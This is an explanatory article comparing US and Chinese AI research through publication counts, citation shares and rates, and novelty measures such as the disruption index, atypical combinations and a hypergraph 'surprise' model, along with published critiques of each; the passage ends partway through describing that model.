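# Measuring US–China competition in AI research with novelty indicators

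## Comparing countries by their research papers

Bibliometrics studies research through publication records, which show who wrote each paper, where they worked, which earlier papers it cited and how many later papers cited it. Governments, universities and think tanks use it to compare one country's science with another's. In artificial intelligence, the comparison between the United States and China draws the most attention, particularly since July 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. For years analysts made that comparison by counting papers and citations. More recently, they have also used novelty indicators, which draw on the same records to estimate how far a paper departed from earlier work.

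The data come from a bibliographic database. A typical record contains a paper's title, authors, their institutions, references, journal and date, according to the *Technical Appendix* of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical agency of the US National Science Foundation. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing publishes a paper with thirty references. The paper cites thirty earlier papers, and if ten later papers include it in their own reference lists, it has ten citations.

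To turn such records into a score for each country, an analyst selects the papers that belong to the field, assigns them to countries by their authors' addresses, gives each paper a value, and adds up the values for each country. The value is 1 if the aim is only to count papers; otherwise it is computed from the paper's citations or contents. Each step involves a choice, which is partly why published results differ.

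What a database leaves out can change a country's score. The work on novelty relies mostly on two databases, Web of Science and OpenAlex. Web of Science, run by the company Clarivate, is a selective index of journals and conference proceedings. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, chose it because researchers who study scientific trends use it heavily and understand how it behaves, according to ASPI's *Methodology* (2024). OpenAlex is free, open and much larger, with over 200 million records according to *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), which drew almost two million AI papers from it. Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues built the novelty measures in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) on Web of Science, then repeated the work on OpenAlex, which covers more venues, including the conferences where leading AI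 research appears. The NCSES figures come from Scopus, a selective index from the publisher Elsevier.

### Volume, impact and novelty

By number of papers, China is now far ahead of the United States across science and engineering as a whole. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026) credits China with about 1.08 million articles in 2024 and the United States with 440,000; ten years earlier the United States had led by 428,000 to 379,000. These counts largely reflect how many researchers a country employs and how strongly it rewards them for publishing, and are weak evidence of whether anyone needed the papers. NCSES warns that incentives to publish differ between countries, and that paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent articles and sell authorship of them, reportedly double their output every year and a half. Even *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications,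 2000-2025* (2025), which measures "research dominance" by a country's share of world output, acknowledges that this share does not capture quality.

Citation impact is the usual remedy. Authors generally cite work that informed their own, so a paper with many citations has probably influenced many people. Averages are a poor summary because most papers collect few citations or none, while a small number collect hundreds or thousands. Analysts instead rank all the papers from one field and one year by citations, take the top 10, 5 or 1 percent, and see which countries those papers came from. They rank within a year because older papers have had longer to accumulate citations. New papers also need time to be cited. In *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*, NCSES allows at least two years before it ranks a paper, so its 2026 figures for highly cited work stop at papers from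 2022.

Citations are a bad guide to novelty. A paper can collect thousands of citations because it opened a line of research, released a convenient dataset, or offers the best available version of a method everybody already used, and the citation count does not distinguish between these cases. Analysts sometimes treat highly cited work as novel anyway. ASPI, for example, describes the most-cited 10 percent of papers as "high-quality, innovative and high-impact research", although the citation data support only "high-impact".

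The distinction between citation impact and originality is central to the comparison with China. *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens with the claim, common among Western observers, that China produces many AI papers but lags in original ideas. Some Chinese scholars agree, including Daitian Li, Tony Tong and Yangao Xiao, whom CSET quotes as writing in *Harvard Business Review* in 2021 that in China "truly original ideas and breakthrough technologies are lacking". Growth in Chinese citations can't refute this claim, because a country could earn citations by developing other people's ideas well. Testing it requires a measure of originality, such as whether later work stops citing the research a paper built on, or whether the paper combined subjects that rarely appeared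 together.

Lockhart and colleagues also object that counts look backward. Publications and citations reflect investments that a country made years ago, and citations trail publications. China's share of world citations lagged its share of world papers by years, partly because there was less earlier Chinese work to cite. Counts are therefore of limited use to a government that wants to know which country will lead a field next.

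### Share and rate

Whatever property a threshold is based on, a country can be scored by the number of its papers that pass or by the share that do, and the two scores can rank the same two countries in opposite orders. Imagine that the world publishes 100,000 papers in a field in one year, so the top 5 percent is 5,000 papers. Country A publishes 40,000 papers, of which 1,600 (4 percent) reach the top group. Country B publishes 10,000, of which 800 (8 percent) reach it.

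A country's share is the percentage of the world's top group of papers that come from that country. Country A has 1,600 of the 5,000 papers in the group, or 32 percent, and country B has 16 percent. A country's rate is the percentage of its own papers that reach the top group, which is 4 percent for A and 8 percent for B. A has twice B's share even though a paper from A is less likely than the average paper worldwide to reach the top group.

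A country's share equals its rate times its number of papers, divided by the size of the top group. The ratio of two countries' shares is therefore the ratio of their rates multiplied by the ratio of their numbers of papers. Country A has half of B's rate but four times as many papers, so its share is twice B's.

The appropriate score depends on the question. Share describes where the world's leading work happens, while rate describes what to expect of a paper from a given country. A country can raise its share by employing more researchers of the same ability, and its rate by no longer publishing its weakest papers, even if it produces no more good ones. Headlines about which country "leads" seldom specify which score they are based on.

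Official US statistics from NCSES confusingly use the name "HCA share" (HCA stands for highly cited article) for a rate, the percentage of a country's articles that are among the most-cited 1 percent. The world average is 1.00 percent by construction. Across all fields, the American rate fell from 1.95 percent for papers published in 2014 to 1.68 percent for those published in 2022, while the Chinese rate rose from 0.42 percent in 2006 to 1.30 percent in 2022. In computer and information sciences, the field that contains most AI research, NCSES puts the 2022 rates at 2.01 percent for the United States and 1.33 percent for China. An extract from the same database six months earlier gave 1.80 and 1.42 percent, so the order of the two countries is more reliable than the size of the gap.

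### Counting AI papers

Analysts agree that China passed the United States in the number of AI papers some time ago, but disagree on exactly when. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) of the RAND Corporation searched Scopus for AI keywords and found that the two countries' paper counts were level between 2008 and 2009. They also doubted that such counts could show who was "ahead", because the two research communities shaped each other's growth and choice of topics, and because nobody had worked out what benefit a country gets from its own papers.

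In *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (2019), Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used the Microsoft Academic Graph database and found that China had passed the United States in total AI papers in 2006. They also ranked each year's papers by citations. Among the most-cited 10 percent, the American share had fallen from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, and the Chinese share had risen to 26.5 percent. They fitted a straight line to the last five years and projected that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10 percent in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025. Five years of data is a thin basis for a six-year projection, and the newest papers in the sample had been out for less than fourteen months, which left little time for citations.

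The forecast held up well over the next few years. CSET found that China's output of AI papers in the top 5 percent rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019, although at 13 leading AI conferences the United States still contributed 51 percent of papers in 2019 and China 31 percent. The forecast can be checked directly for the top 1 percent. In September 2021 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a crowd of forecasters to predict the ratio of Chinese to American AI papers in that group. The actual ratio for 2021 was 0.92. RAND voided the question for 2022 onward because the dataset was no longer available.

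The newest broad figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It counts about 258,000 AI publications in OpenAlex for 2024. China accounts for 17.8 percent of them and the United States for 7.3 percent, just behind India. OpenAlex gives no country for another 39.3 percent. Among papers with a known country, China's share is about 29 percent and America's is about 12 percent. The share with no known country jumped in 2024, which HAI attributes to changes in the metadata, so missing country data may explain some of the three-point drop in the American share that year.

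Chinese papers also received 20.6 percent of AI citations, compared with 12.6 percent for American papers. But given the publication figures, the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese paper, which is the same pattern as with countries A and B.

Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science, found 60,000 AI publications for 2024 in the Dimensions database, less than a quarter of Stanford's total. Under that narrower definition, China published as much as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined and received more than 40 percent of citation attention, according to the company's announcement in UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025). Among AI papers in top journals, however, American work received 42.9 percent of citations in 2024 and Chinese work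 40.2 percent, according to Nature Index data cited in Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*.

The forecast for the top 10 percent has come true, though perhaps not on the predicted date. *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, by the writer Dror Poleg, charts OpenAlex data on papers up to 2022 and shows China ahead at that threshold. ASPI's count for 2021 to 2025 shows a much larger lead. According to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, published on the think tank's commentary site, The Strategist, China now publishes more than three times as many top-10-percent papers in machine learning as its nearest rival. It has also overtaken the United States in natural language processing, where the United States had held a narrow lead.

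It is harder to tell which country leads in the top 1 percent, because papers from 2025 are too recent to rank fairly. Indirect evidence suggests that China has already overtaken the United States. NCSES figures for 2023 imply roughly 127,500 Chinese and 39,800 American papers in computer and information sciences. If these papers reached the top 1 percent at the 2022 rates of 1.33 percent for China and 2.01 percent for the United States, China had about 1,700 papers in that group and the United States about 800. This estimate is crude because it covers all of computing and combines data from two years. It also understates the American number, because the paper counts divide credit for international papers among countries while the rates do not. Even if the American figure were doubled, it would still be lower than China's.

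The United States still leads in the most-cited papers, but its lead is shrinking. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, a much smaller group than the top 1 percent, which for 2024 would be about 2,600 papers. American institutions contributed to 64 of the 100 in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while Chinese institutions went from 33 to 41. The Chinese figure for 2024 excludes Hong Kong, which is listed separately with 15. Cady and Etzioni counted Hong Kong as part of China. Under their rule, China's 2024 total would be between 41 and 56, depending on how many papers have authors in both places, and the American lead might disappear.

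Li Xiuquan of the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, said in July 2026 that the country still trailed the United States in highly cited papers at top AI conferences and had a weakness in fundamental original innovation. Li was speaking at the launch of a national AI index, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The conference figure measures impact, however, so a country could close that gap without becoming more original.

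## Disruption: whether later work stops citing what came before

The disruption index is the most widely used attempt to measure originality from citations. It depends on which papers later authors cite together. If a new method replaces an old one, authors who use it should cite the paper that introduced it and stop citing the papers it built on. If the new paper only refines the old method, they should cite it along with the earlier papers.

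Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith created the index in 2017 to study patents, which cite earlier patents much as papers cite earlier papers. They wanted to distinguish inventions that strengthen existing technology from inventions that challenge it, a difference that citation counts don't measure. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans were the first to apply the index to scientific papers, according to Leibel and Bornmann's review *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023).

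### How the score works

The focal paper is the paper whose novelty the analyst wants to score. Every later paper that cites the focal paper or any of its references belongs to one of three groups, and the index uses the size of each:

- n_f is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references.
- n_b is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
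- n_r is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

The disruption index is then

D = (n_f − n_b) / (n_f + n_b + n_r)

The disruption index equals 1 if all the later papers it counts cite the focal paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite the focal paper along with its references.

Suppose 10 later papers cite an image recognition paper but none of its references, 5 cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 25 cite its references but not the paper. The numerator is 10 − 5 = 5, the denominator is 10 + 5 + 25 = 40, and D is 5/40 = 0.125.

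The paper's score could be very different with the same 15 citations. If the 5 papers that cited both had left out the older work, n_f would be 15, n_b would be 0, and D would rise to 0.375. If 5 papers had cited it alone and 10 had cited it along with older work, D would be −0.125. A single shared reference is enough to put a later paper in the n_b group, even if the author mentioned that reference only in passing.

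The third group, n_r, appears only in the denominator, so increasing it moves every score towards zero. If the references were more popular and n_r were 185 instead of 25, D in the example would fall from 0.125 to 0.025. That makes sense, since the older work is still widely cited. But the same change would raise a score of −0.125 to −0.025, making the paper look less consolidating even though the older work is more popular. Leibel and Bornmann credit Wu and Wu (2019) with pointing out this inconsistency.

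Because the index subtracts n_b from n_f, it also treats disruption and consolidation as opposites. Leibel and Bornmann repeat an example from Leydesdorff and colleagues in which two papers each have an n_f of 10. One has an n_b of 10 and an n_r of 100, which gives a score of 0. The other has an n_b of 100 and an n_r of 10, which gives −0.75. The same number of later papers cited each one without its sources, but many more cited the second together with its sources, continuing the older line of work.

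Analysts must also decide how long to wait for citations. Five years is a common choice, and Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk used it in a 2023 *Nature* paper, which reported that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since 1945. But scores can keep changing for more than ten years, and disruptive papers tend to gain recognition slowly. Waiting ten years would be safer but of little use for comparing countries in AI. In late 2026 an analyst could score no paper published after 2016, the year before Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

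### Displacing the most-cited reference

Most papers score very close to zero. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, explained why by splitting the formula in two:

D = [(n_f − n_b) / (n_f + n_b)] ÷ [1 + n_r / (n_f + n_b)]

The first bracket measures whether papers that cite the focal paper tend to leave out its references. In the worked example it is 5/15, or 0.33. The second compares the number of papers that cite the references but not the focal paper with the number that cite the focal paper. In the example it is 1 + 25/15, or 2.67. Dividing 0.33 by 2.67 gives 0.125 again.

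The size of the second bracket depends mostly on the focal paper's most-cited reference. In a random sample of 1,000 papers, Lin and colleagues found that the most-cited item in a reference list received, on average, 40 percent of all citations to the items in that list. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median paper's most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. Only about 1 percent of papers had more citations than their most-cited reference.

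Lin and colleagues conclude that the index measures relative innovation, meaning how far a paper displaced its most-cited reference, rather than absolute inventiveness. They compare a disruptive paper to the light bulb, which replaced the candle as an answer to the same question. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and its most-cited reference is a rival paper that wrongly proposed a triple helix. In machine learning, the 2003 paper on latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding the topics in a collection of texts, scores 0.42.

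Important papers can also score below zero. The 2001 human genome paper scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6 percent. A 1995 paper reporting an experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted seventy years earlier, scores −0.58, although one of the experimenters won a Nobel Prize for the work. The experiment confirmed the older theory, so later authors kept citing that theory.

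One of the tests that Lin and colleagues offer in support is less convincing than the mathematics. Of 49,077 highly cited, highly disruptive papers, they found that 52 percent shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4 percent if fields were assigned at random. They read this as evidence that disruptive papers give new answers to old questions. But nearly all researchers cite mainly their own field, so the useful comparison would have been with papers that were not disruptive.

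The dependence on one reference matters for AI because a few papers in the field have enormous citation counts. Suppose 100 papers cite a paper and none of them also cite its references. If one of those references has 100,000 other citations, D is 100/100,100, or about 0.001. If only 50 other papers had cited the references, D would be 100/150, or 0.67. A country whose researchers build on the field's best-known work could therefore have lower scores than a country whose researchers cite obscure sources, even if later authors cited both countries' papers in the same way.

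The index can also misrank simultaneous discoveries. In 1974 two groups independently announced the discovery of the J/ψ meson, a subatomic particle, and cited each other. Later papers cited both, so they fell in the n_b group for each. The index ranks the two papers among the least disruptive 1 percent, according to Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive paper?* (2026). An alternative measure from Indiana and Binghamton universities, which uses machine learning to compare the research a paper drew on with the research it inspired, places both in the top 10 percent.

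### Tests against prizes and expert opinion

The original case for the index rested on famous papers. Wu, Wang and Evans calculated an average score of 0.10 for 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers published between 1902 and 2009, high enough to rank in the top 2 percent. They also asked scholars in several countries to name papers that had disrupted or consolidated their fields, and 20 scholars gave 190 responses. The papers they called disruptive averaged 0.21, and those they called consolidating averaged −0.011. A randomly chosen paper from the disruptive group scores higher than one from the consolidating group about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This is good agreement, although the panel was small.

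Later tests with prize-winning papers gave mixed results. In their review, Leibel and Bornmann describe one study that compared 557 Nobel papers with 557 others from the same journals and found almost identical average scores, 0.236 and 0.239. Another found that Nobel papers scored 0.07 higher after adjusting for citations and other factors. A third compared Nobel and Lasker Award papers with ordinary papers with about as many citations and found no statistically significant difference on the standard index. The results depend heavily on the field, the period and how long the analyst waits for citations.

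Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, ran a much larger test on 10.7 million papers from 1990 to 2020. They calculated how often a prize-winning or otherwise honoured paper had a higher disruption score than a paper chosen at random. It did so 63 percent of the time for papers associated with the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and 53 percent for Nobel papers. The figures were well below chance for Lasker Award papers in medicine, at 31 percent, and for papers featured in *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, at 25 percent. Citation counts identified honoured papers better than the disruption index in every group. Combining the two measures noticeably improved the results only for the Turing Award group, which contained just 35 papers.

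Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that prizes are an imperfect standard. Committees reward famous work, which gives citation counts an advantage, and some prizes go to research that consolidates, like the Bose–Einstein experiment. But this defence of the index also weakens the original evidence for it. If a prize doesn't show that a paper was disruptive, the high average among early Nobel papers is weak evidence that the index works.

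The disruption index can also be checked against researchers' opinions of their own papers. *The covariation of disruption indices with researchers' self-assessments*, by Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, compares the two, and later critics of the index cite it as finding no correlation.

### Citation inflation

Reference lists have grown much longer. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. The number of papers has also grown, and together these trends increase the total number of citations by about 5 percent a year, which Petersen and colleagues call citation inflation.

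Longer reference lists lower the disruption index in two ways, even when the research is no less original. If a paper has 50 references, a later paper that cites it has 50 chances to cite one of them too, so more of the citing papers count towards n_b instead of n_f. A longer list also means that more papers cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper, which increases n_r and pushes the score towards zero.

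Petersen and colleagues tested this with simulated citation networks. Average disruption kept falling when reference lists kept growing, but the decline stopped and reversed when they froze the length of the lists partway through. They also compared articles in the journal *PNAS*, which for several years published some in a longer, online-only format. Those articles had 57 references on average, compared with 41 for the rest, but similar numbers of authors and citations. The longer articles' disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

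Lin and colleagues replied that the burden on a paper depends on how famous its top reference is, not how many references it has. They showed that papers with similar values for both parts of their formula had similar disruption scores, regardless of the number of references. This doesn't settle the matter, because the two parts together nearly determine the score, and fixing both leaves little variation for the number of references to explain. Longer lists could still lower the score by changing the parts themselves.

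The dispute also affects the well-known claim by Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas. This claim matters for China, where large research teams are more common than elsewhere. But large teams also cite more references. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million papers and found that the average disruption score falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 items, turning negative at around 11. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, and recalculated the scores. After this change, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They caution that deleting references changes more than the length of the list, so the exercise doesn't prove that length caused the original result.

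Huang and Xie conclude that if two groups differ in how many references they cite, a difference in their disruption scores is not valid evidence of a difference in disruption. This applies to countries as much as to teams, so an analyst comparing American and Chinese papers would first have to check the length of their reference lists.

As a replacement, they proposed 1D, the One-Reference Disruption Index, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) argue that 1D misclassifies papers as disruptive when they developed earlier work, and that larger teams still produce more strongly developmental work after controlling for the length of the reference list.

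The 1D score can rate a paper as highly disruptive when it has displaced only obscure work. Suppose a paper cites one famous source and 19 obscure ones, and 100 later papers cite it, all of which also cite the famous source. Another 900 papers cite only the famous source, and each obscure reference has 5 citations, all from papers that don't cite the focal paper. The standard index is about −0.09, which correctly indicates that the paper displaced nothing important. The 1D score is about 0.9, because it counts the paper as displacing 19 references that hardly anyone cited.

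Lin, Yang and Wu also deny that the standard index depends systematically on the length of the reference list. Zhou and colleagues' results challenge both sides. They found that the standard index falls as lists get longer, as Huang and Xie argue, but that 1D rises more strongly than the standard index falls.

Citation inflation complicates the claim that science as a whole is becoming less disruptive. So do missing references in the databases, which raise the scores of older papers. The best argument for the claim is that studies that don't rely on citations have also found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote, collected 105 studies. Most reported a decline, including some that used the text of patents or the features of cars and mobile phones. Many of the 105 studies use versions of the same index on overlapping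 databases, so their findings are not all independent. The evidence on AI is split. One study in the collection found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents had become less disruptive over two decades.

### Choosing between versions of the index

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants to fix these problems. Some ignore self-citations or leave out n_r. Others count a later paper in n_b only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references, on the theory that a single shared reference may mean little. Zhou and colleagues compared eight versions, and the table below shows five of them. The third column gives the chance that an honoured paper outscores a random one, averaged over five groups of prizes and honours. The fourth shows whether research articles scored higher on average than review articles, which summarise existing work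 and should not be disruptive. The last shows whether scores stayed broadly stable between five and ten years after publication.

| Version | Change to the formula | Honoured paper outscores random paper | Research articles above reviews | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard index | None | 47% | Yes | No |
| Without n_r | Drops n_r from the denominator | 58% | Yes | No |
| Five-reference threshold | n_b counts only papers that cite at least five of the references | 81% | Yes | Yes |
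| ND | Drops n_b from the numerator and divides n_r by the number of references | 83% | No | Yes |
| 1D | Averages separate scores for each reference | 88% | No | Yes |

None of the eight measures did well on every test. The five-reference threshold looks like the best compromise in this table, but it still correlates with the length of the reference list, and it added almost nothing to citation counts in identifying honoured papers. Citation counts alone scored 95 percent on the honoured-papers test.

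Besides the formula, an analyst has to choose how many years of citations to include and whether to exclude papers with very few references. Leibel and Bornmann (2024), in *Specification uncertainty*, tried 45 defensible combinations on the same 77 Nobel Prize-winning papers. The average score ranged from −0.034 to 0.123, so the papers could look mildly consolidating or highly disruptive depending on the combination.

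A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable version of an analysis and reports all the results. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), Leibel and Bornmann used one to test whether small teams are more disruptive. They ran 320 statistical models on 108,322 papers, varying the definition of the index, the number of years and the factors they controlled for. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 models and significantly more disruptive in 38, with no clear effect in the other 60, so researchers who each ran only one model could have published opposite conclusions.

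They then discarded the models they considered hard to justify, such as those that counted citations for only five years. Smaller teams scored higher in 58 of the 60 remaining models, but the effect was tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowered the expected score by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The gap between a typical author and one at the threshold of the most disruptive tenth was about six times as large.

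The analysis did not compare countries, and its papers came mostly from biology and medicine. But it suggests that a small gap between the United States and China would mean little unless it persisted under changes to the formula, the number of years and the controls.

### Young scientists and the ranking of countries

In May 2026 a paper in *Science* used the disruption index to compare countries directly. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans studied 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, according to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, a University of Chicago article (Steimer, 2026). They found that over their careers scientists become better at combining unconnected ideas but less likely to write papers that displace older work. The age of the sources they cite also rises by about a month for each year of their careers.

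Cui and colleagues extended the argument to nations. They wrote that disruptive papers are more common where scientists are relatively young, as in India and China, and that countries whose scientists are older, including the United States, lean towards combining what is already known. *The Economist* concluded that a country benefits from youth in an age of great-power rivalry.

The evidence was a chart that plotted the average career age of each country's authors against the percentage of its papers with a disruption score above zero, with only some of the countries labeled. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, redrew the chart from the data Cui and colleagues had posted online and added the missing names. Iraq came first, with 57.5 percent of its papers above zero, followed by Nigeria with 56 percent. India was 26th with 34.3 percent,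 and China was 66th with 26.9 percent.

Age can't explain these gaps. The average career age was 5.2 years in Iraq, 5.5 in Nigeria and 5.4 in China, yet the Iraqi percentage was more than twice the Chinese one. Larrègue and Gingras consider three possible explanations for the ranking:

- Scientists in Iraq and Nigeria really do produce breakthroughs at a very high rate.
- The index reflects citation habits that have little to do with the scientific content of a paper.
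- The index records the replacement of internationally known references with local ones.

They assume that Cui and colleagues don't believe the first explanation, since the *Science* paper never discusses Iraq or Nigeria. They support the second by noting that the top-ranked countries mostly have small or poorly funded research systems. The ten most disruptive countries averaged 1,836 publications, and the ten least disruptive averaged 27,196. Size alone explains little, however, because the correlation between disruption and number of publications across all countries was only −0.21.

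The third explanation is plausible but untested. Suppose a Nigerian paper applies a foreign method to a local crop. Later Nigerian authors might cite that paper for the method and leave out the original foreign papers. The Nigerian paper's disruption score would rise even though researchers everywhere else still used and cited the original work. Something similar could happen in China, which has a very large domestic research community.

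Larrègue and Gingras also object that a paper needs almost no influence to count as disruptive. If two later papers cite it alone, one cites it with its references and nobody else cites those references, D is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. That is higher than the average for the papers that experts nominated as disruptive. The example is extreme, because it needs references that almost nobody cites or that the database has missed. But the objection fully applies to the country chart, which was based only on whether a score was above zero. A paper with these three citations counts as much there as Watson and Crick's. The number of papers that cite only its references, n_r, makes no difference, because it doesn't affect whether D is above zero.

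The reanalysis seriously weakens the comparison between countries, because Iraq and Nigeria rank highest in the world on the disruption index. If the index is invalid for those two countries, Cui and colleagues need an independent reason to trust it for China and the United States, and the chart doesn't provide one.

The finding about individual careers is stronger. Among 64,385 scientists who published for at least 40 years, the chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive 10 percent fell sharply with age in every field. Disruptive scientists leaving academia earlier can't explain this decline, because everyone in the sample stayed for at least 40 years. Park Jonghwa, a biomedical engineer at South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, raised that possibility, according to Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*. Unless the ranking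 compares each paper only with others from the same year, citation inflation might explain part of the decline, because scientists write their later papers in years when reference lists are longer.

Cui and colleagues also argued that the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994 caused American scientists to cite older work than British scientists did. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the estimated effect was statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. In Web of Science data from 1995 to 2024, they found that the average reference was 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 in British ones. France, Germany and Switzerland still require professors to retire, and none has a higher percentage of disruptive papers than the United States.

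Cui and colleagues do not appear to have answered the reanalysis in print. Two of them, Lin and Wu, defended the index in their October 2026 response to Huang and Xie, but that exchange was about team size.

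## Surprise, prescience and emergence: unusual work and work ahead of the crowd

The disruption index needs citations that take years to accumulate, whereas other measures score a paper by what it combined when it appeared. These measures rest on the theory that new ideas are mostly new combinations of existing ones. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) traces this theory to the economist Joseph Schumpeter in 1934. On this theory, a paper that joins machine learning with plant biology is more novel than one that joins machine learning with statistics, a combination already found in thousands of papers.

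### Atypical combinations

The best-known measure of this kind uses reference lists. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi et al. (2013) took 17.9 million papers from Web of Science and recorded the journals for every pair of references in each paper. A paper with 30 references has 435 such pairs.

Simply counting how often two journals occur together would be misleading, because authors cite large journals so often that any two of them will share many reference lists by chance. Uzzi et al. therefore built a baseline. A computer program swapped citations between papers at random, while preserving how many references each paper had, how many citations it received and how those citations were spread over time. The shuffled data show how often each pair of journals would occur together if authors ignored subject matter. The score for a pair is

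z = (observed count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If two journals occur together 40 times, while shuffling produces 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, the z-score is −6. A negative score means the pair is atypical. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper has many z-scores, so Uzzi et al. summarised them with two numbers. The median describes a paper's typical pair, and the 10th percentile, the score that only a tenth of its pairs fall below, describes its unusual ones. Most papers were very conventional. In the 1990s, half had a median above 99.5, and only 41 percent had a 10th percentile below zero.

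Uzzi et al. found that the papers most likely to be highly cited had mostly conventional pairs of references and a few unusual ones. They called a paper a hit if its citations after eight years put it in the top 5 percent. Among papers with a highly conventional median and an atypical 10th percentile, 9.11 percent were hits. The rate was 5.82 percent for papers with only the conventional median, 5.33 percent for papers with only the atypical pairs, and 2.05 percent for papers with neither. Atypical pairs alone were associated with a hit rate barely above the 5 percent average, so a country whose researchers cited widely and aimlessly could score well on atypicality without producing more influential work.

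Atypicality measures the breadth of a paper's sources, so it can miss original papers that draw on a narrow range of work. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, a founding work of computer science, had seven references, all to mathematics and logic. Li and colleagues point out that it would score very low on atypicality. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer cited mainly other AI research, so it would probably look ordinary too, although the transformer replaced the previous standard design for processing language.

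Li and colleagues think this pattern is general. They argue that breakthroughs usually displace an idea within their own field, and that combining distant fields seldom does this. In about 40 million papers, they found that the more atypical a paper's references were, the lower its disruption index tended to be. Lin and Wu, working with James Evans, had reported the opposite in 2022, using the median z-score instead of the 10th percentile. The direction of the relationship therefore depends on how an analyst summarizes the same z-scores. Li and colleagues also cite a study of 230,000 physics papers in which atypical pairs were a better sign of interdisciplinary work than of Nobel Prize-winning work.

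### How the surprise model works

Scoring pairs can miss what is unusual about a larger combination, because three subjects may often occur two at a time but never all together. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, built a model that scores the whole set at once. Both also co-wrote the study of countries by Lockhart and colleagues, which uses the model.

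The model represents the literature as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of points. In the content version, the points are keywords, and each paper is a link that joins all its keywords. In the context version, the points are journals and conferences, and each paper joins all those it cites. Shi and Evans fitted the two versions separately.

Every keyword i has a position, written θ_i, which is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Each entry θ_id is the probability that the keyword belongs to a hidden dimension d. Nobody defines the dimensions in advance, but they end up resembling scientific fields. The proximity of a combination h is the probability that all its keywords belong to the same dimension:

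proximity(h) = Σ_d Π_{i∈h} θ_id

The proximity of two keywords is the product of their probabilities in each dimension, added up over all dimensions. With only two dimensions, roughly computing and biology, "image classification" might have the position (0.9, 0.1), "neural network" (0.8, 0.2) and "protein structure" (0.05, 0.95). The proximity of "image classification" and "neural network" is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For "image classification" and "protein structure" it is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14.

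Scientists also combine things because they hear about them constantly. Each keyword therefore has a salience, r_i, which reflects how prominent it is in the literature. The expected frequency of a combination is its proximity multiplied by the salience of every keyword in it:

λ_h = proximity(h) × Π_{i∈h} r_i

If the saliences are 15 for "image classification", 20 for "neural network" and 4 for "protein structure", the model predicts 0.74 × 15 × 20 = 222 papers with the first two keywords, and 0.14 × 15 × 4 = 8.4 with "image classification" and "protein structure". It treats the actual number of papers as a Poisson variable, a random count whose average is the predicted number.

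Shi and Evans used a computer to adjust the positions and saliences until the combinations found in real papers became as probable as possible. There are too many possible combinations to check, so each step compares a batch of real ones with an equal number of random ones that no paper contains. The positions can change from year to year, but each year's depend on the year before.

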